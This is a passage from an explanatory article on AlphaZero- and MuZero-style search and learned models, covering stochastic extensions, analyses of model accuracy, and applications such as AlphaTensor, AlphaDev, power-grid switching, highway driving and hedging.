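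This is good evidence that the method can learn a long game of chance with modest hardware. It is weaker evidence of which part of the method is responsible, because the team did not run the same program without chance nodes or with a different way of sampling them. The difficulty ratings are for the program, and the team has not tested whether people find the same versions hard.

### Amber Eye and AlphaDefect

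The original Slay the Spire is a much harder test. *Amber Eye* (8e9f, 2026), a developer's report on an engine of the same name, describes training a network with AlphaZero's techniques on one desktop computer. The network started with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games in a month, less than a third as many as AlphaZero played in chess, and on far less hardware.

Amber Eye then played 100 runs as the Ironclad, one of the game's characters, at Ascension 20, the highest difficulty. It won 90, including 19 in a row. Searching 262,000 positions per move took 30 to 60 minutes per game. The searches during training must have been far shorter, since the computer was then finishing about five games a second.

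The engine has no access to the seed or state of the random number generator, and it played the 100 runs in the real game rather than in its own simulator. It therefore could not look up which cards it would draw when choosing its moves. This matters a lot for interpreting the result, because a search of that size with access to the seed could find many of its future draws.

The result is self-reported, though the developer, 8e9f, has posted videos of all 100 runs. If every run had the same chance of winning, 90 wins in 100 would be consistent with a true win rate of about 83% to 94%. 8e9f describes the engine as approaching the level of the best human players, a more modest claim than AlphaZero's chess results supported.

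AlphaDefect, the agent for the sequel, shows that a strong player of this kind of game doesn't need AlphaZero's training loop. Chen and colleagues trained it without any search, using proximal policy optimization, which adjusts the network towards actions that turned out better than expected. Each character's network learned from 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions. Playing its top choice every time, AlphaDefect won 62% to 77% of runs at the highest difficulty, depending on the character, while human players of all levels won 11% to 20% of the runs they uploaded.

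Adding a search in the hardest fights raised AlphaDefect's win rates to between 68% and 80%, about three to six percentage points higher per character. This gain is small compared with AlphaGo Zero's gain from search. The two engines play different games, so their win rates don't show which training method is better. Chen and colleagues also didn't test how strong their network would have become if it had learned from the search.

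## What happens when there is no exact simulator?

Amber Eye could train on millions of games because its developer had a working simulator of Slay the Spire. Nobody has an exact simulator of a river, a patient or a busy road. An agent can still act in these settings and see what happens, but it can't test an action before taking it. AlphaZero's search relies on such tests, trying hundreds of actions before every move.

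DeepMind's MuZero (2019) replaces the simulator with a learned model, a neural network that predicts what would follow each action. MuZero trains this model together with the policy and the value on the agent's own games.

### Three learned functions

MuZero splits the work among three functions:

1. The representation function *h* turns the observations so far, such as the recent screens of a video game, into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers.
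2. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
3. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

In symbols, with *k* counting the imagined steps,

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

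The search runs *h* once, at the root, and does not use the real game after that. Each simulation follows the PUCT rule down the tree to an untried action, applies *g* to get a reward and a new hidden state, applies *f* to get priors and a value, and passes the total of reward and value back up the tree.

Training works by unrolling the model along games that the agent has already played. Suppose the program picks the position after 20 moves of a stored chess game. It computes the hidden state for that position, then feeds the next five moves of the game to *g*, one after another. This gives six hidden states, and *f* produces a policy and a value for each. The program compares each policy with the search probabilities stored at that point in the game, each value with the return from there, and each reward with the one the agent received:

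$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Bigl[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\boldsymbol\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Bigr] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here *u* is the actual reward, *z* the return, π the search probabilities, and the last term again penalises large weights. The corrections pass back through all five steps, so *g* learns to produce hidden states that are still useful several moves later.

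MuZero learns to predict only reward, value and policy, because its search needs nothing else at each node. Most earlier learned models were trained to predict the next screen, or a compressed version from which they could rebuild it. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that this uses most of a model's capacity on detail that doesn't matter for the decision, and that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation. MuZero's hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real position. In their words, "the agent can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning accurate.

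Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning in it gives the same returns as planning in the real environment. A model trained only for this gets no direct signal about anything else, which is a weakness. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a tiny ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The game depends on that ball, but MuZero learns about it only through the points and values that follow.

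### Results on board games and Atari

MuZero used the same 800 simulations per move as AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and became slightly stronger in Go, although its network had 16 blocks of layers for each evaluation, compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden states store earlier computation, so each further step through the model refines the judgement of the position. Searching with the learned model still worked as well as searching with the exact rules when the programs had ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

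On Atari, MuZero beat R2D2, the best earlier agent, in 42 of 57 games. R2D2 uses no model or search. Its median score, 1,921% of human level, was close to MuZero's, but MuZero trained on about half as many frames and took 12 hours instead of five days.

MuZero still needed 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, repeats the search on old games with the newest network, which gives fresh training targets without new play. With 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, it reached a median score of 731%, compared with 431% for the best previous agent with that amount of data.

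Search helped less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose only slightly with longer searches and levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the network played well even without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought the model was perhaps less accurate in Atari.

### A bear in the forest

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always lead to the same next hidden state. The MuZero paper left random transitions for later work. Planning uses averages, so the main problem with such a model is not that it can only predict an average.

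Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a bear. An agent can stay at home, which is worth 0.6, or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5, and then either hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly costs 0.5, and running away earns nothing. The best plan in the forest is to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, which is worth

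$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5,$$

so the agent should stay at home.

Now suppose that the agent has visited the forest many times and learned to behave sensibly there. It hugs 95% of the teddy bears and, by mistake, 5% of the grizzlies. A model like MuZero's starts from the hidden state at home and receives two actions, "visit" and "hug", but not the sight of the bear. It learns the average reward that followed these two actions in the agent's past. Of all the bears that the agent hugged, 95% were teddy bears, so the model predicts

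$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-0.5) = 0.925.$$

The search assigns a value of 0.925 to visiting the forest and hugging whatever turns up, so the agent goes to the forest, where its average reward is at most 0.5. The prediction summarizes the data correctly, but in the data the agent chose to hug *because* it had seen a teddy bear. The value after the two actions therefore already reflects what the agent observed between them. In the search, the hug is chosen before that observation, so it carries no information about what is in the forest.

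An agent that hugged at random would have learned the correct value for this plan, 0.25. The error appears only once the agent has learned to act well in the forest, and more experience doesn't remove it. With each visit, the model learns that going there is worth about 0.5, but nearly all the recorded hugs are still of teddy bears.

Looking ahead only one step would have avoided the mistake, because the value that the model learns for "visit" alone averages over both bears and comes to about 0.46, less than 0.6. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, that a deterministic model can be good enough for planning a single step even in a random environment. Errors start when the search makes further choices after an event that the model has left out.

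This may be why MuZero did so well on Atari, where chance plays a small part. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), the MuZero team reran the Atari games with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random instead of taking the new one. The mean and median scores hardly changed. Chess is harder if the program has to predict its opponent's replies instead of searching through them, because the replies then behave like random events. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021), Ozair and colleagues trained programs on this version of chess without letting them play. Their model, which could represent several possible replies, did significantly better than MuZero.

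Rezende and colleagues fix this by giving the model a summary of what the agent saw. The summary can be any quantity through which the agent's observations affect its action, such as its probabilities of hugging and running. The model then learns that hugging gives a reward of 1 when the agent was inclined to hug and −0.5 when it was inclined to run. It also learns that each inclination occurs half the time, so the estimated value of the forest is again 0.5.

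### Learning the dice

DeepMind's Stochastic MuZero addresses this by including random events in the model. It uses afterstates and chance nodes, as a search with known dice would, but it has to learn the possible random outcomes and their probabilities. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* adds two functions to MuZero's three. The first takes a hidden state and an action and returns an afterstate. The second takes the afterstate and returns its value and a probability for each of 32 chance codes. The dynamics function then takes an afterstate and a code and returns a reward and the next hidden state.

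No one tells the program what the codes mean. During training, a further network, the encoder, takes the observation that came next in the real game and picks one code for it. The model unrolls with that code, so it learns what follows each kind of outcome. The loss gains three terms:

- the error in the value of the afterstate;
- the error in the predicted probabilities of the codes;
- a penalty that pushes the encoder's output towards a single clear code.

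During a search there is no next observation to encode, so the program draws a code according to the predicted probabilities. In the bear example, one code would come to represent the teddy bear and another the grizzly. The tree would branch on these codes, so the search could choose to hug the teddy bear and run from the grizzly.

In backgammon, the model learned to use 21 codes, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice. It beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon with a far smaller search, and it kept improving with more simulations. In Go, it put all the probability on one code and played as well as ordinary MuZero.

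The clearest comparison comes from 2048, a single-player puzzle. The player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid, equal tiles merge into their sum, and after every move a new 2 or 4 appears on a random empty square. The MuZero and AlphaZero figures below are rounded from HyperAI's *2048 On 2048*, a table of published results. The rest come from *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), a thesis that also includes tests of its own programs.

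| Program | Source of the random tiles | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Learned model without chance | About 300,000 |
| AlphaZero | Exact simulator | About 500,000 |
| Stochastic MuZero | Learned model with chance codes | About 510,000 |
| Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel search, 3 simulations per move in training | Learned model with chance codes | 394,645 |
| Lookup tables for small patterns of tiles, with tree search | Exact simulator | 553,499 |

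Having to learn the rules therefore did not lower Stochastic MuZero's score, whereas leaving out chance lowered MuZero's by about 40%. Stochastic MuZero needed 100 billion training positions to reach the score in the table, and after 10 billion it scored only about 250,000. The lookup tables, a much simpler method, can learn from more than a trillion positions because each one takes so little computation.

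Stochastic MuZero's advantage over MuZero may also depend on the implementation. In *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of tree-search programs, it was only slightly better than MuZero at 2048, and its performance began to decline when the new tile could have five different values instead of two.

Voelcker and colleagues found a flaw that can affect any model of chance if it trains with MuZero's loss. Suppose the model draws its own random outcome and the loss compares the value of that outcome with what happened in reality. Apart from noise that no model can remove, the average loss is

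$$\bigl(\text{error in the average value}\bigr)^2 + \text{variance of the model's predictions}.$$

In the earlier choice between two actions, B led either to a position worth 0.6 or to a loss, and averaged 0.44. A perfect model of B has a training loss of 0.23 because of the variance, while a model that always predicts 0.44 has none, so training favours the model without chance. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. They also recommend learning the values from real states in the ordinary way, because the training loss otherwise pulls the values of the good and bad outcomes together.

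Stochastic MuZero keeps MuZero's loss, but during training it follows the code for the outcome that actually occurred, which should reduce the mismatch. In Voelcker and colleagues' experiments, stochastic models did better than deterministic ones in some environments but not all.

### Where the learned model is accurate

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested the model separately from the rest of the program. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a series of actions with the total reward from the real environment.

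For the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost exact one or two steps ahead and grew steadily worse up to the five or ten steps used in training. He and colleagues also ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, and the error was larger for less likely sequences. When they used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later and better policies, the errors were large in the pole and spacecraft tasks. These errors limit how much the search can improve the policy, because it can't find a better plan if the model gives that plan the wrong value.

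Replacing the network's prior with equal probabilities for all actions showed how much the search relied on it. The search still worked with the exact simulator. With the learned model, it worked to some extent for the pole and failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. With the prior restored, searching in the learned model beat the network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than searching in the exact simulator did. In Breakout, it did not beat the network alone.

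In MuZero, the prior points the search to promising moves and also keeps it among actions that the agent often takes, which are the ones the model predicts well. He et al. suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from the model's effect on what the network learns, and less from planning itself, but they tested only small or simple tasks.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained an extra network, a decoder, to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the imagined boards were accurate for several moves and blurred after about 20. In Atari games, the scores and small moving objects, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, blurred sooner, and the picture became much worse after more than five steps, the number MuZero was unrolled for in training. The decoder couldn't recover the ball in Breakout even from the hidden state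 of a real screen. MuZero still played these games well, because the search averages over many imagined futures and corrects some of the errors, but very large search trees made it play worse.

### How much the search adds

If the model is reliable only near the current policy, what is the search for? Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched off parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9 × 9 Go. The scores are medians over the tasks, scaled so that an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

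| Use of the full search | Score |
|---|---|
| None: the agent looks only one step ahead, to compute training targets | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it gives the network better targets and leads the agent into situations that are more useful to learn from. Searching in the final test added little except in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. The gain in Go agrees with AlphaGo Zero's huge gain from search, and the small gains in most other tasks suggest that Go is unusual. Even in Go, a search only two steps deep was enough to train a reasonably strong network.

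Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the exact simulator in the final test. The median gain was only about two points. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator contains facts that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again. With the learned model, using 625 simulations gave scores a median of 4.7 points lower than using the normal number.

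Even an exact simulator does not correct a bad value estimate. Replacing the tree search with one that tries every action equally made scores collapse, even in the exact simulator. The value network had been trained on few of the states that unlikely actions lead to, and it sometimes rated them far too highly. The same problem limited the gains from search on new mazes in a small version of Pac-Man. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes did somewhat better when they searched an exact simulator of an unfamiliar maze, but they stayed far below an agent trained on that maze.

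### When the training simulator is out of date

A simulator can be exact when training ends and wrong a year later. If a road closes after a self-driving car is trained and its search still uses the old map, the car may plan to drive down that road, and searching longer won't correct the mistake. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) studies the easier case, in which the search uses an updated simulator but the network has not been retrained.

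The agents had to cross an 8 × 8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, passing two horizontal walls that each had a gap at one side. Some agents trained with the gap on the left in the upper wall and on the right in the lower one, and others trained with the reverse. The gaps moved after training. Reaching the goal earned 1, discounted by 5% per step, so a direct route of 14 moves earned 0.49. An agent that hadn't reached the goal after 100 steps got nothing. AlphaZero trained with 64 simulations per move.

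When both gaps had switched sides, AlphaZero mostly failed, even with many more simulations, because a search corrects a wrong value slowly when bumping into a wall carries no penalty. Suppose the network still values the square in front of a closed gap at 0.6 and the way round at 0.4. Each simulated bump leaves the agent on the same square and reduces the value only by the 5% discount. It takes eight bumps in a row to bring 0.6 below 0.4, and the average in the tree falls even more slowly because it includes the earlier, higher values.

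Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search:

- They set the exploration constant *c* to 0, so that the search follows the best values found so far and builds a deep tree instead of a wide one.
- They kept the relevant part of the tree after each real move instead of starting again.
- They blocked loops by removing any action that leads back to a state already on the same path.

The new search, which they call Extra-Deep Planning, performed almost optimally in every version of the maze with few simulations. The figures are averages over ten trained networks, each tested ten times. They had also tried different values of *c* for AlphaZero and found that 0 and 0.1 worked best, so its failure was not due to a lack of tuning.

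Loop blocking mattered most. Without it, the return dropped to nearly zero at every search length compared. In another test, an agent started near a closed gap and built a tree of 512 nodes. Without loop blocking, the search stayed in the corner behind the wall, but with it, the search repeatedly found the goal. Restarting the tree or restoring exploration hurt performance mainly when there were few simulations.

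These are tiny mazes without randomness or hidden information, and the change happened only once. Loop blocking also relies on the absence of randomness. If a stuck valve opens one time in five, trying it again is sensible, even though a failed attempt leads back to the same state.

The search must detect that the environment has changed before it can adapt. Tamassia's master's thesis, *Change of Plans! Adaptive AlphaZero Planning Methods for Novel Test Environments*, uses the network's value estimates to detect changes. If the network gives the current square a value of 0.6 and the discount is 5% per step, the value should rise to about 0.78 after five steps along the network's preferred route. If the agent is still on the same square in the updated simulator, its value is still 0.6, so something is blocking the route.

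### Learning without practice

MuZero corrects its model's mistakes by acting on them in the real environment. If the model overestimates a plan's return, the search chooses that plan, the agent earns less than predicted, and the result becomes training data. A system that can't practise in the real environment can't correct its model this way. Its model will be most reliable for the actions usually taken by the people or programs in its records, and a long search will tend to find unusual plans whose returns the model overestimates. The drop in scores at 625 simulations is a mild version of this problem, in agents that had practised. A system that can't practise should probably search less and stay closer to its prior than AlphaZero does.

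Learning from records can still work well. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* reports that MuZero Unplugged, a version that trains on a fixed set of recorded Atari games, scored 6,335 on the game Alien. A network trained to imitate the recorded play scored 2,670, and DQN, an older method that could practise by playing the game, scored 2,767. But these records came from agents that were still learning, so they included many mistakes. The records of a well-run reservoir or power station contain few mistakes, so they give little information about what happens after a bad decision.

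Human records can cause the same problem as the bear example. Doctors send patients home when they look well, and the reason may not be recorded. Rezende and colleagues point out that a model could learn from such data that leaving the hospital makes people healthier. Chance codes don't solve this if the doctor saw something that nobody wrote down, because the encoder can only sort outcomes by what the record contains. A search in that model would recommend discharging patients early, and more simulations would only concentrate the search further on that choice.

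## How has the method done outside games?

In early 2018, soon after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, several researchers doubted that the method would be of much use outside games. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Doctors and negotiators have to act on partial information, unlike chess and Go players, who see the whole board. A self-driving car's goal is also much harder to write down than winning a game. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, added that all the results so far came from settings that a computer could simulate perfectly.

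Researchers have since used the method on two kinds of problem. In a design problem, the program looks for one good object, such as an algorithm or a circuit. Nothing is random, and a computer can check the answer. In an operating problem, such as running a power grid, the program has to make a series of decisions while weather, breakdowns or other people change the situation.

### Multiplying matrices

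Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes eight multiplications by the usual method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and some extra additions. This saves a lot of work on large matrices, because each entry of a 2 × 2 matrix can stand for a block of a larger one, and multiplying blocks takes much longer than adding them. Using Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

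Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for better methods into a one-player game for a DeepMind program called AlphaTensor:

- The state is a three-dimensional grid of numbers, a tensor, which at the start encodes the rule for multiplying matrices of a given size.
- An action is a choice of three lists of small whole numbers, which together describe one multiplication. The program subtracts their product from the grid.
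- The reward is −1 for every move. If the grid still isn't all zeros when the moves run out, there is a further penalty, based on an upper limit for the number of moves still needed.

Once the grid reaches zero, the moves add up to a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move.

In most cases there are more than a trillion possible moves, so the network proposes a sample of them and the search considers only those. Adding up randomly chosen moves gives a grid with a known solution, so the team made five million of these grids and trained the network to imitate their solutions. Training on both the random grids and the real targets worked much better than training on either alone.

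In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in 50 years. Applied repeatedly to 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this method uses 22% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. For ordinary numbers, where the method does not apply, AlphaTensor reduced the count for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Combining its algorithms improved the best known counts for more than 70 matrix sizes.

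AlphaTensor's network predicts a range of possible returns for each position, and its search uses an optimistic value from that range, whereas AlphaZero uses the average. This makes sense only in problems without chance, where a good line of play works every time once found, because a high return in a game of chance may have been luck.

### Sorting numbers

Programs usually sort a long list by splitting it up and calling small routines that sort three, four or five items. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, estimate that computers run these routines trillions of times a day. Their program AlphaDev, also from DeepMind, tries to improve them. Its state is the routine written so far and the contents of the processor's memory after the routine runs on test inputs. An action adds one machine instruction. The reward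 depends on how many test outputs are correct and how short or fast the routine is.

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46. For four items it only matched the existing 28. One of the savings comes from a step where the standard routine computes the smallest of three numbers A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's routine computes the smaller of A and B, which gives the same result with one instruction fewer.

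Some sorting routines handle lists of varying length, and for these a shorter program is not always faster. AlphaDev's reward was therefore based on measured speed, and the new routines took 4 to 6% less time than the human ones. LLVM's standard C++ library, which several million people use, adopted routines for sorting three, four and five items based on AlphaDev's discoveries. This was the first change to that sorting code in more than a decade. Sorting five items became up to 70% faster, but sorting more than 250,000 items became only about 1.7% faster.

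The team also tried a simpler method, which makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the improvements. Starting from nothing and using at least as much computation as AlphaDev, it failed to find the best routines after trying up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev with less computation on routines for inputs of fixed length, but did worse on those for inputs of varying length. AlphaZero's method therefore helped most where there was no good solution to start from, or where a program's length was a poor guide to its speed.

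### Proofs, circuits and codes

In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, also counts DeepMind's AlphaProof among AlphaGo's descendants. AlphaProof's state is the list of statements it still has to prove, written in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. An action is one step of a proof, and the reward favours short proofs. Lean rejects every invalid step, so a finished proof is certain to be correct. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though with far more time than the contestants had.

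Academic groups have taken on smaller design problems. Programs for quantum circuit synthesis add one gate at a time until the circuit performs a required operation, and they get a higher reward for circuits that use fewer resources. *Unitary Synthesis with AlphaZero via Dynamic Circuits* (2025) trains its network with short searches and can then search for longer on a particular target, which is practical because circuit design has no deadline. PolarZero builds the small matrices behind polar codes, a type of error-correcting code, and its reward is higher for matrices that take less computation to decode. On this measure, the 16 × 16 matrix it found roughly matched those that experts had designed by hand but did not improve on them.

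Dean puts the gains of the specialised DeepMind systems at 5 to 30%. Two applications of the more general MuZero approach, video compression and memory allocation on chips, gained about 4% each.

### Switching a power grid

When a power line carries too much current for too long, it disconnects. Its load then moves to other lines, which may fail in turn and cause a blackout. Operators usually respond by paying some power stations to produce more and others less. They can also change how the lines connect inside a substation, which reroutes the power at almost no cost, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

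In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) trained a program to choose these switches on a simulated grid with 118 substations. They first cut the 72,958 possible actions to the 2,000 that a brute-force search had picked most often. Each episode replays a week of generated supply and demand in five-minute steps, and lines from a fixed list fail at random times. The program won an international competition for grid controllers in 2022. The table gives the results over 520 test episodes.

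| Controller | Share of steps survived | Power changed per step |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 19.2% | 0 |
| Changes power production only | 74.5% | 989 MW |
| Tests every switch one step ahead | 61.1% | 0 |
| Uses the network's top choice | 50.4% | 0 |
| Tests the network's top 25 choices one step ahead | 65.3% | 0 |
| Full tree search with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 0 |
| Combines the network's top five choices with changes in production | 82.1% | 396 MW |

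The last row is a useful result, because the combined controller survived longer than the conventional one and changed 60% less power. The row above it is harder to interpret. Dorfer and colleagues present it as an upper limit, because the tree search ran on a copy of the environment that contained the future, including the line failures. Their search also chooses the action with the longest surviving branch anywhere in the tree. The controller can follow that branch if it knows the future, but otherwise the longest branch might be the one in which, by luck, no line failed.

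The tree had no chance nodes, and the program used a hand-written estimate instead of a learned value. The estimate assumes that the current reward will continue, and the program trained faster and performed better with it. The team trained with 64 processor cores and one graphics card, and thought that a learned value might do better than the estimate with more computation.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared an AlphaZero-style program with simpler ones on a grid of 14 substations. The strongest of the simpler programs combined some hand-written rules with proximal policy optimization, the search-free method that trained AlphaDefect. It survived 91.8% of the time. The AlphaZero-style program survived 92.8% of the time with its original reward and 98.4% with a simpler reward. These figures are averages of each run's best result, so they somewhat overstate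 every program's performance. The AlphaZero-style program also needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the strongest simpler program.

The network contributed little to this result. A version whose search used neither the network's priors nor any value estimate still survived 90% of the time, and it needed fewer training steps than the original. A version with a learned value was so slow that it hadn't finished training after 72 hours. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the skill may come more from the search and from rules taken from physics than from the learning. The competition's history supports this, because when the organisers repeated the 2022 task in 2023, a program that combined proximal policy optimization with hand-written rules won.

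### Driving on a highway

*Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2019) adapted AlphaGo Zero to drive a simulated truck on a four-lane highway. Every 0.75 seconds, the program can keep its settings, adjust its cruise control up or down, or change lanes to either side. The reward is highest at the desired speed, with a small penalty for each lane change. In the harder of two tasks, the truck starts in the leftmost lane and has to reach an exit on the right after one kilometre.

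Chance enters through the other drivers' speeds, which vary at random, and through their hidden traits, such as their preferred speed and their willingness to let others in. The search handles the random speeds with progressive widening. With the team's settings, the tree holds only about ten outcomes for an action after 2,000 visits. The program estimates the hidden traits from how the cars move, and the search then treats the most likely estimate as correct.

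After training, the program reached the exit in all 100 test episodes. Plain Monte Carlo tree search with the same 2,000 simulations succeeded in 70% of them, a rule-based driver in 54%, and the network without search in 14%. The program's success therefore depended mostly on search, but the network made the search far more efficient, since the trained program did as well with ten simulations as plain search did with 2,000.

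The program did not have to learn to avoid crashes, because a separate rule removed every action that would cause one. The search also predicted the other drivers with the same model that controlled them in the simulation. Real drivers do not follow that model exactly, and the team did not test the program in traffic. *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (2025) continues work on such planners by adding tree search to an existing one, so that it can look further ahead than the usual limit of about six seconds.

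### Hedging and inventory

An investor who has sold a call option has to pay the buyer if a share price rises above an agreed level. She can hedge, or protect herself, by holding some of the shares and adjusting the amount as the price moves. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaZero with deep hedging, a method widely used in finance. Deep hedging trains a chain of small networks, one for each trading date, by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction improves the result.

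Researchers designed markets in which deep hedging should struggle. In one, a trade costs 0.25 per share up to a maximum of 0.05, so buying 0.6 of a share costs no more than buying 0.2. The value of the first trade then has two peaks, and deep hedging tends to settle on the one nearest its starting point. Over 100 training runs, deep hedging chose the better peak about 26% of the time, while AlphaZero chose it every time. In a market with a much finer range of prices, the figures were about 13% and 97%.

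AlphaZero's search drew price movements from the same probabilities that generated the simulated market. To remove this advantage, Maggiolo and colleagues also trained MuZero and deep hedging on identical sets of 10 to 500 price histories, and MuZero reached the same accuracy with fewer histories. They did not use real market data or compare AlphaZero with any other reinforcement learning method. They also consider deep hedging more practical for portfolios of many assets, because AlphaZero needs a more complicated computing set-up.

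*DeepStock* (2026) describes an inventory system that uses a much simpler method than tree search. By October 2025 it was deciding when to restock every product on Alibaba's consumer platform. Its network predicts a target stock level, and the order is the target minus the goods already in stock or on their way, or zero if that is negative. This is a classic inventory rule with a learned target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, with this rule, proximal policy optimization overtook a rival method after seven settings had been tried, rather than 32. In older inventory tests, deep reinforcement learning matched good rules of thumb only after extensive tuning.

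### Why design problems have gone better

Design problems share two advantages with board games, exact rules and harmless failures, but so did the driving and hedging experiments, where AlphaZero's method also did well. In those experiments, the search used the same model as the test environment, and a simulated loss harmed nobody. Performance can drop when a program leaves the simulator. A sorting routine that works in training is the same routine when it runs in the C++ library, but a grid controller that survives 82% of simulated time could do much worse on a real grid, where equipment fails in ways the simulator leaves out.

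A design problem also needs only one success. AlphaTensor trained for a week with 1,600 chips generating games, and a single game that ended in 47 moves was enough to set the record. The failed games used only computing time, but no operator would use a grid controller that performed well one week in a thousand.

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof are better known than Dorfer and colleagues' grid controller partly because they are DeepMind projects. DeepMind also had far more hardware, and nobody knows how well a grid controller would do with the same resources. But DeepMind also chose which problems to work on, and in every application that Dean lists, including video compression and memory allocation, a program can retry the same input using nothing but more computation.

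Some of the doubts from 2018 now look wrong. Programs can beat human champions despite hidden information, at least in games. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program called Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, by 15 games to one with four draws. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, and a second network predicts the hidden pieces so that the program can search likely positions.

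Stating a goal is still difficult, as the grid experiments show. Zetto and colleagues tried a reward that was a weighted combination of four aims, including stability, cost and spare capacity, and the program survived only 56% of the time. It survived 98.4% of the time with a reward that was 1 if the grid was still running and 0 if it was not. That simpler reward does not measure how close the grid came to failing.

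In 2018, Quanta Magazine mentioned protein folding as a problem that a program might learn to solve as a game. That hope did not work out as expected either. DeepMind made a breakthrough in protein folding with AlphaFold, but Dean does not think AlphaFold inherited its main ideas from AlphaGo.

Finn's point about perfect simulation has held up best. None of the grid, driving or hedging programs in these studies was used in real operation. As a cautious first step, Dorfer and colleagues proposed that the program suggest switching actions to a human operator, who would test them in a standard grid simulation and decide whether to use them. Their demonstration produces suggestions in less than a second, but it also runs on a simulated grid.

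## How can hard constraints be built into the search?

Filtering out forbidden actions, as Hoel and colleagues did with their simulated truck, works when a program can tell at once that an action breaks a rule. Some breaches show up only many steps after the decision that made them unavoidable. Others can be identified only from a total, such as the number of late deliveries in a day. The search needs larger changes when breaches become detectable later.

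### Illegal moves

AlphaZero removes illegal moves from the network's probabilities with what researchers call a mask. If move A in the PUCT example were illegal, the priors of B and C would rise from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, and no simulation would try A.

The alternative to masking is to allow every action and subtract a penalty for breaking a rule. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking that uses chess as its test case, notes that a finite penalty only discourages forbidden actions, while an infinite one amounts to a mask.

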